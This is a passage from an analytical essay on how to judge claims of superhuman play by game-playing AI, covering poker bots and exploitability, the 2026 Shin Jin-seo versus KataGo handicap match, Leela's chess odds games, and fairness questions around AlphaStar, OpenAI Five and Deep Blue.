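DeepStack, developed by researchers in Alberta and Prague, solves the next part of the hand afresh whenever it must act, instead of following a blueprint. A neural network estimates what each possible holding is worth beyond that point. Moravčík and colleagues prove that if the network's error is at most ε, DeepStack's exploitability stays below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where T is the number of rounds of regret minimisation and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The proof does not cover the version that played people, which considered only a few bet sizes so that it could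 act quickly.

The International Federation of Poker recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries to play DeepStack online in late 2016. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands, with prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars for the best three. Eleven finished. DeepStack won 492 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand in chips. Correcting for luck with a method called AIVAT changed this to 486 and reduced the margin of error from ±220 to ±40. Three of the eleven finishers ended ahead in chips, including the top-ranked player, who was up by 515 mbb per hand. But by AIVAT's estimate, DeepStack outplayed all eleven, ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

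Luck cannot explain DeepStack's win, but its opponents may have been too weak for the win to show superhuman play. DeepStack's margin was almost ten times what professionals call sizable, and two of the players who finished lost faster than they would have by folding every hand. The players described themselves as professionals when they signed up, but Brown and Sandholm say they were not specialists in heads-up no-limit.

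Libratus faced four such specialists, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, at a casino in Pittsburgh in January 2017. They played 120,000 hands over 20 days. Each was guaranteed $20,000 of a $200,000 prize pool, and the remaining $120,000 was shared according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. Libratus won 147 mbb per hand and finished ahead of all four. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 80 mbb on each side. They calculated the p-value as if the hands were independent, although both sides adapted during the match. Carnegie Mellon University, where they worked, announced winnings of more than $1.8 million in chips, but the published rate gives about $1.76 million at $100 per big blind.

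The four specialists had time and money to look for weaknesses, which makes this a harder test than the short chess and Go matches. Libratus also repaired some of the gaps they found. Each night it selected up to three of the opening-round bet sizes that the players had used most and its blueprint handled worst, and computed proper replies to them.

Pluribus played six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019 against professionals who had each won more than $1 million. In one experiment, five players chosen each day from a group of 13 played at a table with one copy of Pluribus, for a total of 10,000 hands over 12 days. The group split $50,000 based on their results. In another, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies. The copies did not know who their opponents were and could not deliberately work together.

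| Program and opponents | Hands | Program's winnings (mbb per hand) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, 33 professionals | 44,852 | 486, by AIVAT | 446 to 526 |
| Libratus, four specialists | 120,000 | 147, in chips | about 65 to 230 |
| Pluribus, five people at each table | 10,000 | 48, by AIVAT | −1 to 97 |
| Pluribus, one person against five copies | 10,000 | 32, by AIVAT | 3 to 61 |

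Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was winning, which gave a p-value of 0.028 for the experiment with five people. The two-sided interval in the table just includes zero. Facebook AI, which took part in the research, announced that Pluribus would have won about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar. That figure is corrected. Kim and Sandholm (2026) report in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that Pluribus lost in actual chips.

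The claim for Pluribus therefore depends entirely on AIVAT, and Kim and Sandholm show how the method can go wrong. Using the published hands from the Pluribus experiment, they adjusted the estimates of what situations are worth until the corrected scores came out as they wanted. One set of estimates showed all 14 players winning more than 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings come from the others. Other estimates let them "prove" either that Pluribus had won or that it had lost. They conclude that researchers must set the estimates before seeing the hands, and they add that the original Pluribus result was correct.

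A six-player result is also weaker evidence of how an AI compares with any one opponent. Brown and Sandholm had preferred two-player poker for Libratus partly because a bad player at a larger table can make a mediocre one look good. In the Pluribus experiment with five people, they could not measure any single professional's win rate, so a very good player may have matched Pluribus while others lost to it.

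### Strong programs that a tailored opponent could beat

None of these matches measured exploitability. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, estimated it for leading programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, in which research groups' programs play each other. Their method, local best response, plays real hands against a program. The method's one advantage is access to the probability that the program will take each action with each possible holding.

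After each action by the program, the method updates the probability that the program holds each of the 1,326 possible pairs of cards. It then chooses the bet with the highest expected gain, assuming that either the program folds at once or nobody bets again. This strategy is crude but legal, so the best possible opponent would win at least as much.

Each of the competition programs lost more than 3,000 mbb per hand to it, four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. Most of these losses came from card abstraction, because a program that treats different hands as identical sometimes bets far too much on the weaker ones.

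In that year's competition, fewer than 24 mbb per hand separated the top three programs in their matches with each other. Slumbot had beaten Act1, but it lost more to local best response, 4,020 mbb per hand compared with 3,302 for Act1. The competition results did not show that either program was so vulnerable. Brown and Sandholm found a similar conflict between match results and exploitability while testing Libratus. When they removed rarely chosen actions from its blueprint, it narrowly beat the previous best program instead of narrowly losing to it, but its strategy became more predictable and so easier to exploit.

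A human opponent could not have copied the attack directly, because it needs the program's probabilities, and the programs Lisý and Bowling tested had not beaten top professionals. But the finding is a reason not to take a winning record as proof that a program is hard to exploit. A program can beat everyone it meets and still lose heavily to an opponent built to beat it, as later happened with Go programs.

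DeepStack did much better on this test. Lisý and Bowling's local best response lost at least 350 mbb per hand to it under every setting that Moravčík and colleagues tried. This is only weak evidence that DeepStack has no weaknesses, because local best response can miss them. It lost 536 mbb per hand to another program when both sides could only fold, call, bet the pot or go all in, although the best possible opponent under the same restriction would have won 90. Calculating a program's exact exploitability in full heads-up no-limit hold'em is not yet feasible.

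In the smaller heads-up limit version, where the rules fix the size of every bet, researchers can calculate how much a strategy would lose to its best possible opponent. The program Polaris beat professionals at this version in 2008. In 2015 the program Cepheus essentially solved it, with a strategy so close to equilibrium that even the best possible opponent would gain almost nothing. Even without a match against people, this result supports the claim that no human could come out meaningfully ahead of Cepheus in the long run.

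### Stratego, Fog of War chess and Generals.io

Later programs extended these methods to games in which players hide much more than two cards. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. DeepMind's program DeepNash reached third place among the human experts on the online platform Gravon in 2022, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

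*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes a successor called Ataraxos, whose developers report that it beats top players. Through self-play, one neural network learned to arrange the pieces and another learned to move them. A third learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, and a search uses those guesses to improve each move during a game. Training cost a few thousand dollars.

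In Fog of War chess, pieces move as usual, but players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. A poker program can start solving from the shared cards and the bets, which all players know are public. Fog of War chess lacks this starting point because neither player knows exactly what the other can see. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, developed a search that does not need it. They report that their program, Obscuro, is significantly stronger than the previous best program and than human players, including the world's best.

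*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that plays an online strategy game in which players expand across a partly hidden map in real time. The program took first place in all ten weekly rankings of the public two-player ladder over two months. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, so they won about a quarter and more than a third of their games. Its true win rate is estimated at 68% to 79% against the first player and 49% to 77% against the second, so those 50 games alone don't rule out that the second player is its equal.

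## Handicap games as a measure of the gap

When one player wins nearly every game, the score stops showing how far ahead that player is. By the Elo formula, a program rated 800 points above a champion should score 99.0% against him, and one rated 1,200 points above should score 99.9%. In 100 games without a handicap, the champion would take about one point from the weaker program and probably none from the stronger, which is too small a difference to tell the programs apart. If a handicap brings the weaker program's score down to 50% and lowers both programs' ratings equally, the stronger one should still score about 91%, and 20 games with each would usually show the difference.

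Go and chess players used handicaps long before computers. In Go, the weaker player takes Black and places extra stones on the board before White's first move. Among amateurs, one rank of difference corresponds to about one stone. In chess, the stronger player starts without one of the pieces (called giving odds) or accepts less time on the clock. A handicap is fair when each side scores half the points, and its size measures the gap between the players in stones, pieces or minutes.

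### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. According to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, the Korea Baduk Association (baduk is Korean for Go) organised the match to mark ten years since Lee Sedol's games against AlphaGo. Lee had played on even terms, but Shin received two stones. Son Min-ho reported for the Korea JoongAng Daily that Shin chose two stones because he thought people could not beat AI in an even game and that three stones would make him the favourite.

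Two stones gave Shin a lead of about 18 points. The broadcast's software put his chance of winning at 99% before KataGo's first move, but such software assumes that players of its own strength will finish the game, so the figure did not predict how a person would do. KataGo had an overwhelming record against professionals from the same starting position, and had often beaten them at three or four stones, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*. Many experts said that even one win for Shin would be a success, and The Korea Times reports that some analysts thought a human might need six stones.

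Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had no overall limit but had to play every move within 20 seconds. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that KataGo also had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. The Go site Tygem ran the program on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, and the Korea JoongAng Daily reports that it could search 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If each variation is a visit, KataGo had over six times the 4,096 visits per move at which Wang and colleagues rated an earlier version much stronger than any human.

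Shin spent months preparing. According to the Korea JoongAng Daily, he told reporters that at first he could not win any practice games at two stones against a program of similar strength, but that he won more as he went on. He planned to avoid fights, where one misread capture can lose more points than the whole handicap is worth. He put his chances below 10% if a game turned into a fight, and at 60 to 70% if he reached the endgame, when players settle the last borders between their territories. Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026) gives his overall estimate as about 10%, which may be the same remark without the condition about fights.

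In the first game, on 17 July, KataGo's second move was an unusual approach from three spaces away. Shin thought it lost KataGo about a point but said it made a month of preparation useless. He kept his lead into the middle game, but on move 103 he tried to split two groups of white stones, and the software's estimate favored White for the first time. KataGo then captured five of his stones in the lower right. Shin resigned after 245 moves, almost 29 points behind, with nearly two hours left on his clock.

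Two days later Shin steered the opening into a joseki, an established sequence that experts know by heart. According to IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, its 53 moves settled about a quarter of the board in about five minutes. This left KataGo less room to complicate the game. Shin then broke his own rule and cut a large white group in the centre in two. KataGo's counterattack lowered his estimated chance of winning to 89%, but he won by 4.5 points after 290 moves.

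KataGo opened differently in the deciding game on 21 July. Shin spent 2 minutes 25 seconds on his first move and chose a line he had not studied, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다*. He avoided large fights, built territory from the top of the board into the centre, and won by 11.5 points after 221 moves.

Shin beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap, but some headlines left out the handicap, and Kyunghyang Shinmun wrote that his wins proved human free will could overcome the perfection of AI. Shin said that his result did not compare with Lee's single win over AlphaGo, and that he could not say with confidence that he would beat KataGo consistently even with two stones.

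The final margins suggest how far apart the players still were. Shin started each game about 18.5 points ahead and won two of them, by 4.5 and 11.5 points, so KataGo gained about 14 and 7 points on him. From an even start, the same play would have lost both games. This comparison is rough, because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points for safety. But Shin did not think his defensive approach would work in an even game, and said he would have to go back to his usual fighting style to have any chance.

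A 2–1 score is weak evidence about whether two stones is the fair handicap, since the 95% interval for Shin's chance of winning a game runs from about 9% to 99%. The result does count against the most pessimistic forecasts. If Shin had had a 10% chance in each game, he would have won two or more of the three less than 3% of the time, and a player who needed six stones would have done even worse. Asked about a harder test, Shin suggested keeping the two stones but giving KataGo two or three points back, according to NOWnews' *人類的逆襲！圍棋世界第一申真諝2：1逆轉擊敗最強AI「KataGo」*. He thought this would be extremely difficult but not impossible.

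People have also improved since 2016. NOWnews puts today's KataGo two to three stones above the AlphaGo of that year. If that is right, and two stones is about fair for Shin, he is now at least roughly as strong as the program that beat Lee. Nobody has tested this, and handicaps between different pairs of players may not add up exactly. Still, Park Jung-sang, a 9 dan professional who commentated on the match, told The Korea Times that even three stones would have been difficult if people had not spent ten years learning from AI.

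Handicap stones measure the gap only in ordinary play. A strong amateur gave a top Go program nine stones and still beat it by using the cyclic attack, which a later section explains.

### Chess with pieces missing

By December 2025, versions of Leela Chess Zero built to give odds had completed over a million games on the website Lichess, most of which they started without their queen. Leela is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run these versions, had aimed for them to win a rapid match at knight odds against anyone in the world. In *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, he recalls that a decade earlier most people on a computer chess forum thought this would never be possible.

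*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the best record at knight odds before Leela belonged to Komodo Dragon, a strong commercial engine, which won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters. In 2024 Leela, using a network trained for odds games, won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 in an unofficial match with the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players. Nakamura drew the match at queen odds, in which both sides had very little time, but lost the matches at knight odds and rook odds.

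People did better with more time. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played Leela at knight odds. He had an hour per game, while Leela moved almost instantly. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes a score update showing him ahead 4–3 with one game left, which guaranteed him at least a tie. In November 2025, seventeen players, none of them a grandmaster, played Leela at rook odds at a club in Jerusalem, with 90 minutes a side. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports those games alongside fast ones against grandmasters from the world's top 50.

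In March 2026 Leela's developers offered $300 to the first titled player to win a series of 30 fast games in which Leela played without a queen and the human without a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), five grandmasters tried and only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, after a losing first day.

| Opponent of the program | Program gives | Human's time | Program's score | Reported by |
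|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters, three matches (Komodo Dragon) | knight | rapid | 7–14 (33%) | Marcogio9 |
| Lenderman, 2024 | knight | 15 min + 10 s a move | 15–3 (83%) | Marcogio9 |
| Benjamin, January 2025 | knight | 60 min + 30 s | 3–4, one game left | Blass |
| Nakamura, 2025 | knight | blitz | 14–2 (88%) | Kaufman |
| Nakamura, 2025 | rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 (68%) | Kaufman |
| Top-50 grandmasters, 2025 | rook | 3 min + 2 s | 44.5–14.5 (75%) | Leela Chess Zero |
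| Club field in Jerusalem, 2025 | rook | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 (71%) | Leela Chess Zero |
| Xiong, March 2026 | queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 (41%) | Leela Chess Zero |

The two sets of rook-odds games show how much the time control matters. The top grandmasters had an average rating of 2714 and the Jerusalem players 2166, yet Leela scored about the same against both. By the Elo formula, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones. Leela itself played at blitz speed in Jerusalem, so most of the difference of nearly 600 points comes from people playing better with more time to think. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* uses this effect to measure the gap. Any player strong enough to win at knight odds in long games must have a "fair time control", a shorter limit at which the match is even.

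Leela Chess Zero's developers estimate that, in long games, a knight is fair odds for a grandmaster rated about 2600 and a rook for a player rated about 2400. These estimates are shaky because the developers had only two knight-odds games from Jerusalem, both wins for Leela, and many of the rook-odds opponents were teenagers whose ratings probably lagged behind their strength.

The score also depends on whether the human plays for a win or a draw. Leela often allows a draw by repetition when it is still far behind, and weaker players accept while stronger ones play on for a win. Partly for that reason, Leela's performance in Jerusalem rose to 2417 when the developers counted only the titled opponents. An amateur rated 2082 on Lichess posted three games on the forum in which he drew with Leela at rook odds by keeping the position closed and shuffling his king back and forth. Nakamura, who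 played for wins, scored less than a third of the points.

### How training changes the handicap

A program that plays the best moves in an even game can play badly from a lost position. An ordinary engine assumes its opponent will find the best replies, so when every move loses, it chooses the one that loses most slowly, even if another would set a problem that most people would fail to solve. In the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (Kaufman, 2024), Uri Blass gives the example of an engine that gives up a rook rather than allow a checkmate its opponent might have missed.

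Leela's developers first adapted the program to odds games with a setting called contempt, which makes it treat its opponent as weaker than itself. Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster, explains that creating and keeping tension matters much more in odds chess than finding the best moves, and that a program may have to sacrifice more pawns to do so. The setting worked less well as the handicap grew. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that when the bishops were missing, the ordinary network seemed to play as if they were still on the board.

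The developers then trained networks on odds games against an opponent that imitated strong human play. These networks learned which positions people tend to misplay. They also avoid even trades, because being a piece down matters more when fewer pieces are left. Kaufman's example is that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4.

More search does not always help such a program. The network rates a trap highly because people fall into it, but a deeper search may find the one reply that refutes it and discard the move. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who is unsure of the details, writes that for this reason earlier versions played worse with more than roughly 1,000 simulated continuations per move.

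The gap that handicap games measure depends on how the program was trained. At knight odds, Komodo Dragon scored 33% against its grandmaster opponents and Leela scored 83% against Lenderman. If the opponents were equally strong, that is a difference of 400 rating points by the Elo formula. Both programs would have beaten any of these grandmasters easily in even games. A handicap result therefore applies to one program trained in one way, and a poor score may only mean that its developers did not train it to play when behind in material.

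The same may be true of KataGo. After the match in Seoul, Shin said its weakness was being too perfect, because it does not take desperate risks when behind. A human in KataGo's position would have tried something unsound in the deciding game to force a complicated fight. If developers trained a Go program against imitations of human players, as Leela's team did in chess, it might win more often when giving a two-stone handicap without being stronger in an even game.

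## Whether human and machine play under equal conditions

Contests between people and programs can contain advantages that nobody chose or measured, unlike a handicap, which is deliberate and known to both players. These advantages are easy to overlook in chess and Go, because both sides see the whole board and take turns. A real-time video game keeps running while the players think, so someone who sees more of the map or clicks faster can win with a worse plan.

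### Seven kinds of fairness

Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, list seven respects in which a contest between a person and a program can be unfair:

1. Input, or what each side perceives. A person may have to click on a unit to learn its health, while a program may receive the health of every unit as a list of numbers.
2. Output, or how each side acts. A person has to move a mouse, which takes time and sometimes misses.
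3. Experience, or time spent playing. OpenAI (2019) estimates that its program for the video game Dota 2 had played the equivalent of 45,000 years against itself.
4. Knowledge that others compiled. Deep Blue had an opening book, and tournament rules forbid people to consult one during a game.
5. Computing power.
6. Psychology. Only the person gets tired or frightened.
7. Common sense. A person who sees a cracked wall in a new game guesses that a bomb will break it. This dimension usually favours people.

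Some differences between human and machine are hard to measure. Canaan and colleagues suggest comparing power in watts or energy in joules, but a brain also uses energy for things other than the game, and it is unclear whether the energy used for learning should count. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a program that needs one consumer graphics card to play. Training it together with 11 other programs took 384 of Google's specialised chips for 44 days.

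In contests between people, custom settles most questions about which conditions must be equal. Weight classes and doping rules address physical differences, but a player who knows more openings or stays calmer gets credit for it, while the same advantages in a machine can look unfair.

Narrowed rules are a separate problem, which Canaan and colleagues discuss as a complaint about OpenAI's Dota program. Faster reactions help one side win a game, whereas narrowing the rules changes the game itself, so a win supports a claim about the changed game.

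### AlphaStar in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. They can see only the parts of the map near their own units, and the camera shows a small piece of the map at a time, so a player directing a battle can't watch their base closely. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), and most professionals specialise in one.

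DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate recorded human games, then had it play against a growing league of versions of itself. In December 2018 it won all five games against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and all five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) puts MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players. TLO was a Zerg specialist who had to play Protoss, because this version played only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map. DeepMind also used different programs from the league for different games, so what a player learned in one game might not apply in the next.

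AlphaStar played these ten games without a camera, receiving the attributes of every unit visible to its side across the whole map at once. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, said in an online question session that DeepMind had relaxed the camera restriction mostly for computational reasons.

AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, which made the program look slower than both men. Five days after publishing these figures, DeepMind clarified that rapid-fire keys, which register many repeated commands, had inflated TLO's count, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. An average over a whole game reveals little about such bursts. A battle may last only seconds, and a player who gives more useful orders in that time can win it with a smaller army. According to Canaan and colleagues, the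 main criticism of AlphaStar was that it controlled many units at once too efficiently.

In January 2019, MaNa won a live game against a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* pointed out that AlphaStar lost as soon as it was without one of its superhuman advantages. But the new version had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the league that produced MaNa's earlier opponents, and one game is very little evidence.

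DeepMind got better evidence by training two new versions of AlphaStar, one limited to a camera view and one without that limit. The camera version was almost as strong on DeepMind's internal rating scale. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had beaten the professionals through better decisions, not through faster clicks, quicker reactions or a wider view. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because the ratings came from games between programs and the comparison did not vary click speed.

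Vinyals and colleagues later tested both factors. A version trained only to imitate people beat the strongest built-in opponent they used 96% of the time with the wide view and 87% with the camera. They also trained versions under different limits on action speed. Halving the limit lowered the rating by only 4 points, from 1,540 to 1,536, while cutting it to a tenth lowered it by about 400. Removing the limit also lowered the rating, to 1,392. They suggest that the program may then have spent its training refining fast combat instead of learning varied strategies. These results make it less likely that AlphaStar's strength came entirely from speed. However, the opponents were again programs, so the tests don't show how much speed helps against people, who can't match it.

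DeepMind then tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's public ranking system, often called the ladder. DeepMind worked out the conditions with professional players and Blizzard, the game's publisher.

| | December 2018 | Ladder, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View of the map | all visible units at once | movable camera |
| Limit on actions | looser | 22 non-duplicate actions in any 5 seconds |
| Delay | 350 ms on average | about 110 ms, plus a wait between observations averaging 370 ms |
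| Setting | Protoss against Protoss, one map | all three races, four maps |
| Opponents | two professionals | players who met an anonymous account |
| Result | 10 wins in 10 games | 61 wins in 90 games |

Under the new limits, AlphaStar's peak speeds fell below its opponents'. Depending on the race, it peaked at 571 to 823 effective actions a minute, and they peaked at 873 to 4,166. It kept a few advantages, such as selecting units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can. TLO said its control no longer felt superhuman. He was well placed to judge because he had played the earlier version, but he was also on the team and a co-author of the paper.

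AlphaStar's final ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, and Vinyals and colleagues place it above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. By their figures, roughly 60 people ranked above the Protoss version and more than 200 above the Zerg version. TLO's rating was about 6,335. By the ladder's formula, he would win 54% of his games against the Protoss version and 81% against the Zerg version. With 30 games per race, the margin of error on the Protoss rating is about 300 points, so that version may have been stronger than TLO. The result does not show that AlphaStar was better than the best humans.

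The ladder test also left out opponents who try to find weaknesses. DeepMind hid AlphaStar's identity and, in an earlier round, stopped testing after the anonymity broke down. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this test does not directly measure how easily someone could exploit the program by playing it repeatedly.

### OpenAI Five in Dota 2

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls one "hero" with special abilities, collects gold to buy items, and helps to destroy a building in the other team's base. OpenAI Five controlled each of its five heroes with a separate copy of the same neural network.

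Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that at every step the program received about 16,000 values covering everything its team could observe, while a person has to click around the map to gather the same information. The researchers do not think this gave the program a significant advantage over people. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a typical human visual reaction. But its reaction time did not vary with the state of the game, whereas a person may react more slowly because they are looking elsewhere. Canaan and colleagues cite the researcher Mike Cook, who noticed that the bots interrupted spells and combined abilities in ways that seem impossible for people.

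The narrowed rules were a bigger departure from the normal game. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the rules excluded items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts decided what each hero bought. Two teams of five can be chosen in about 4.9 million ways from 17 heroes, compared with about 2 × 10^16 ways from 117. Professional teams could not use their knowledge of the other 100 heroes against OpenAI Five. OpenAI tried to expand the set to 25, but after several weeks of training, the program had reached only about the 95th percentile of players with those heroes, well short of professional level.

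An earlier rule change had shaped how the program played. In August 2018 OpenAI Five won two of three games against a team that GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* places in the 99.95th percentile. In those games, every hero had its own indestructible courier to deliver items, whereas the normal game gave each team one courier that opponents could kill. The extra couriers kept the bots constantly supplied with healing items, so they could keep attacking when human players would normally retreat.

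Seventeen days later, with the normal courier rule restored, OpenAI Five lost both its games against professionals at The International, the game's world championship. As with AlphaStar's camera, several things had changed at once. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the opponents were much stronger, a third party had chosen the heroes, and the program had trained with the normal courier for only six days. OpenAI did not think the courier rule had caused the losses.

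On 13 April 2019, after much more training, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. A team of equal strength would win both games a quarter of the time, and Berner and colleagues acknowledge that one match does not prove that the program can handle the range of strategies human opponents might try. From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI therefore let the public play against the program, using the same limited set of heroes.

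OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team had abandoned the game, sometimes right after the teams chose their heroes. Without those games, the win rate is 99.0%. The 99.4% is a share of games, although GamesBeat's headline applies it to players. Of the 3,193 teams that took part, 29 won at least once, including one team that won ten games in a row.

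Luck cannot explain that streak, because a team with a 1% chance in each game would win ten in a row about once in 10^20 attempts. OpenAI had switched off learning during the event, so teams could repeat whatever had worked, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes. ONE Esports' *OpenAI’s bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that players discussed weaknesses on Reddit and Discord, and quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman calling the scripted parts "a clear weakness". Brockman also said that nobody had found the easy tricks that defeat ordinary game bots. Most teams never won and a few could win repeatedly, which fits both observations. OpenAI then retired the program as a competitor, so players had only four days to find out how far the winning methods would spread.

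### Deep Blue's logs and preparation

Kasparov's complaints about his 1997 defeat were mostly about what each side knew of the other. IBM could study every game he had published, but he had no games by the upgraded Deep Blue to study. Shin Jin-seo, by contrast, spent months in 2026 practising against a program similar in strength to KataGo. Canaan and colleagues quote Deep Blue's developers as saying that they prepared most thoroughly for the openings they expected Kasparov to play, but that none of this preparation came up in the match. The preparation may still have affected him, because he avoided his usual openings to get the machine out of its prepared moves.

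The rules also allowed IBM's team to change the program between games, and the team did so. Kasparov could adapt too, and according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, after losing the first game in 1996 he studied how the program played and used the weaknesses he found to win the match. But if developers can repair the machine overnight, what a player has learned about its weaknesses may be out of date by the next game. In poker, Libratus's nightly repairs made its opponents' knowledge out of date in this way.

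Kasparov also wanted Deep Blue's logs, which record what the machine calculated before each move. Seeing them during the match could have helped to settle his suspicion of human help, and a player could use them to prepare for a match. In his Time essay *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, he wrote that IBM had still not given him the complete printouts. He asked for a rematch of ten games, one every second day, with advance access to logs of ten Deep Blue games. He also complained that IBM had designed the venue for the machine's convenience, but added that losing was his own fault because he had accepted the conditions.

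IBM later published Deep Blue's logs, and there is no good evidence of human help. The complaint about preparation is stronger, though the result still stands. Kasparov knew little about how Deep Blue played, so its win supports a narrower claim than a win over a champion who had studied it.

### Choosing conditions to fit the claim

Canaan and colleagues argue that a completely fair contest is impossible, because the machine would have to be essentially human. Attempts to equalise the two sides lead to absurd results. If the human is allowed an opening book, and then spare boards to try out moves, the next step is to allow a chess engine, and the match is then between two engines. Making the machine play worse under pressure, to imitate nerves, would defeat the purpose of building a strong player.

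Unequal conditions are a good objection to using a game to decide whether a machine has human-level intelligence, which is the claim that Canaan and colleagues examine. The narrower claim that a program is superhuman at a stated task under stated conditions doesn't require the two sides to be alike, but whoever makes it must name the differences that could have decided the result. For example, "OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 with 17 heroes" is accurate, but leaving out "with 17 heroes" would claim more than the match tested.

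Whether speed is an unfair advantage also depends on the claim. If DeepMind claims that AlphaStar makes better strategic decisions than professionals, the test has to limit its clicking speed, which could otherwise explain its wins. If the claim is only that AlphaStar wins games of StarCraft II, speed is part of the ability being tested. Canaan and colleagues cite Haomiao Huang, who argued that it was good for AlphaStar to exploit its advantages because the research was meant to help solve real-world problems. People who want a machine to manage a power grid, for example, would have no reason to slow it down to human reaction times.

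Chess rules limit only the time on the clock, so Deep Blue was allowed to examine positions much faster than a human. But the time limit can greatly change the gap between human and machine, as Leela's games at rook odds showed. Anyone claiming that one side reasons better at chess would therefore have to specify how long each may think. Set-problem competitions raise similar questions about time and hardware.

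If the machine has an advantage, a win is weaker evidence of its skill, but a loss is stronger evidence that it is behind. OpenAI Five, for example, lost at The International in 2018 even though it received all the visible information at once. Limits on the machine have the opposite effect. AlphaStar played on the ladder at lower peak speeds than its opponents, so its rating probably understates what it could do without those limits.

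### Table tennis and drone racing

These choices are harder to avoid with robots, because designers decide how strong the robots are and where their sensors go. Canaan and colleagues mention a proposal by Peter Stone and others for football between robots and people. Under its rules, robots could not run much faster than a person and could communicate only through sounds that people can hear. The aim was that if the robots won, most people would agree that they had won at football.

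Ace, a table tennis robot built by Sony AI, watches the game through nine cameras placed around the court, according to Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026), while a human player has only one viewpoint. In April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both its matches against professionals, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace beat seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026 under official competition rules, including Miyuu Kihara, whom Sony ranks 26th in the world. These results are the company's own. They support the claim that Ace wins matches against professionals, but they don't show that it is better than the best players or that it reads the ball's spin better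 than a person would from the same viewpoint.

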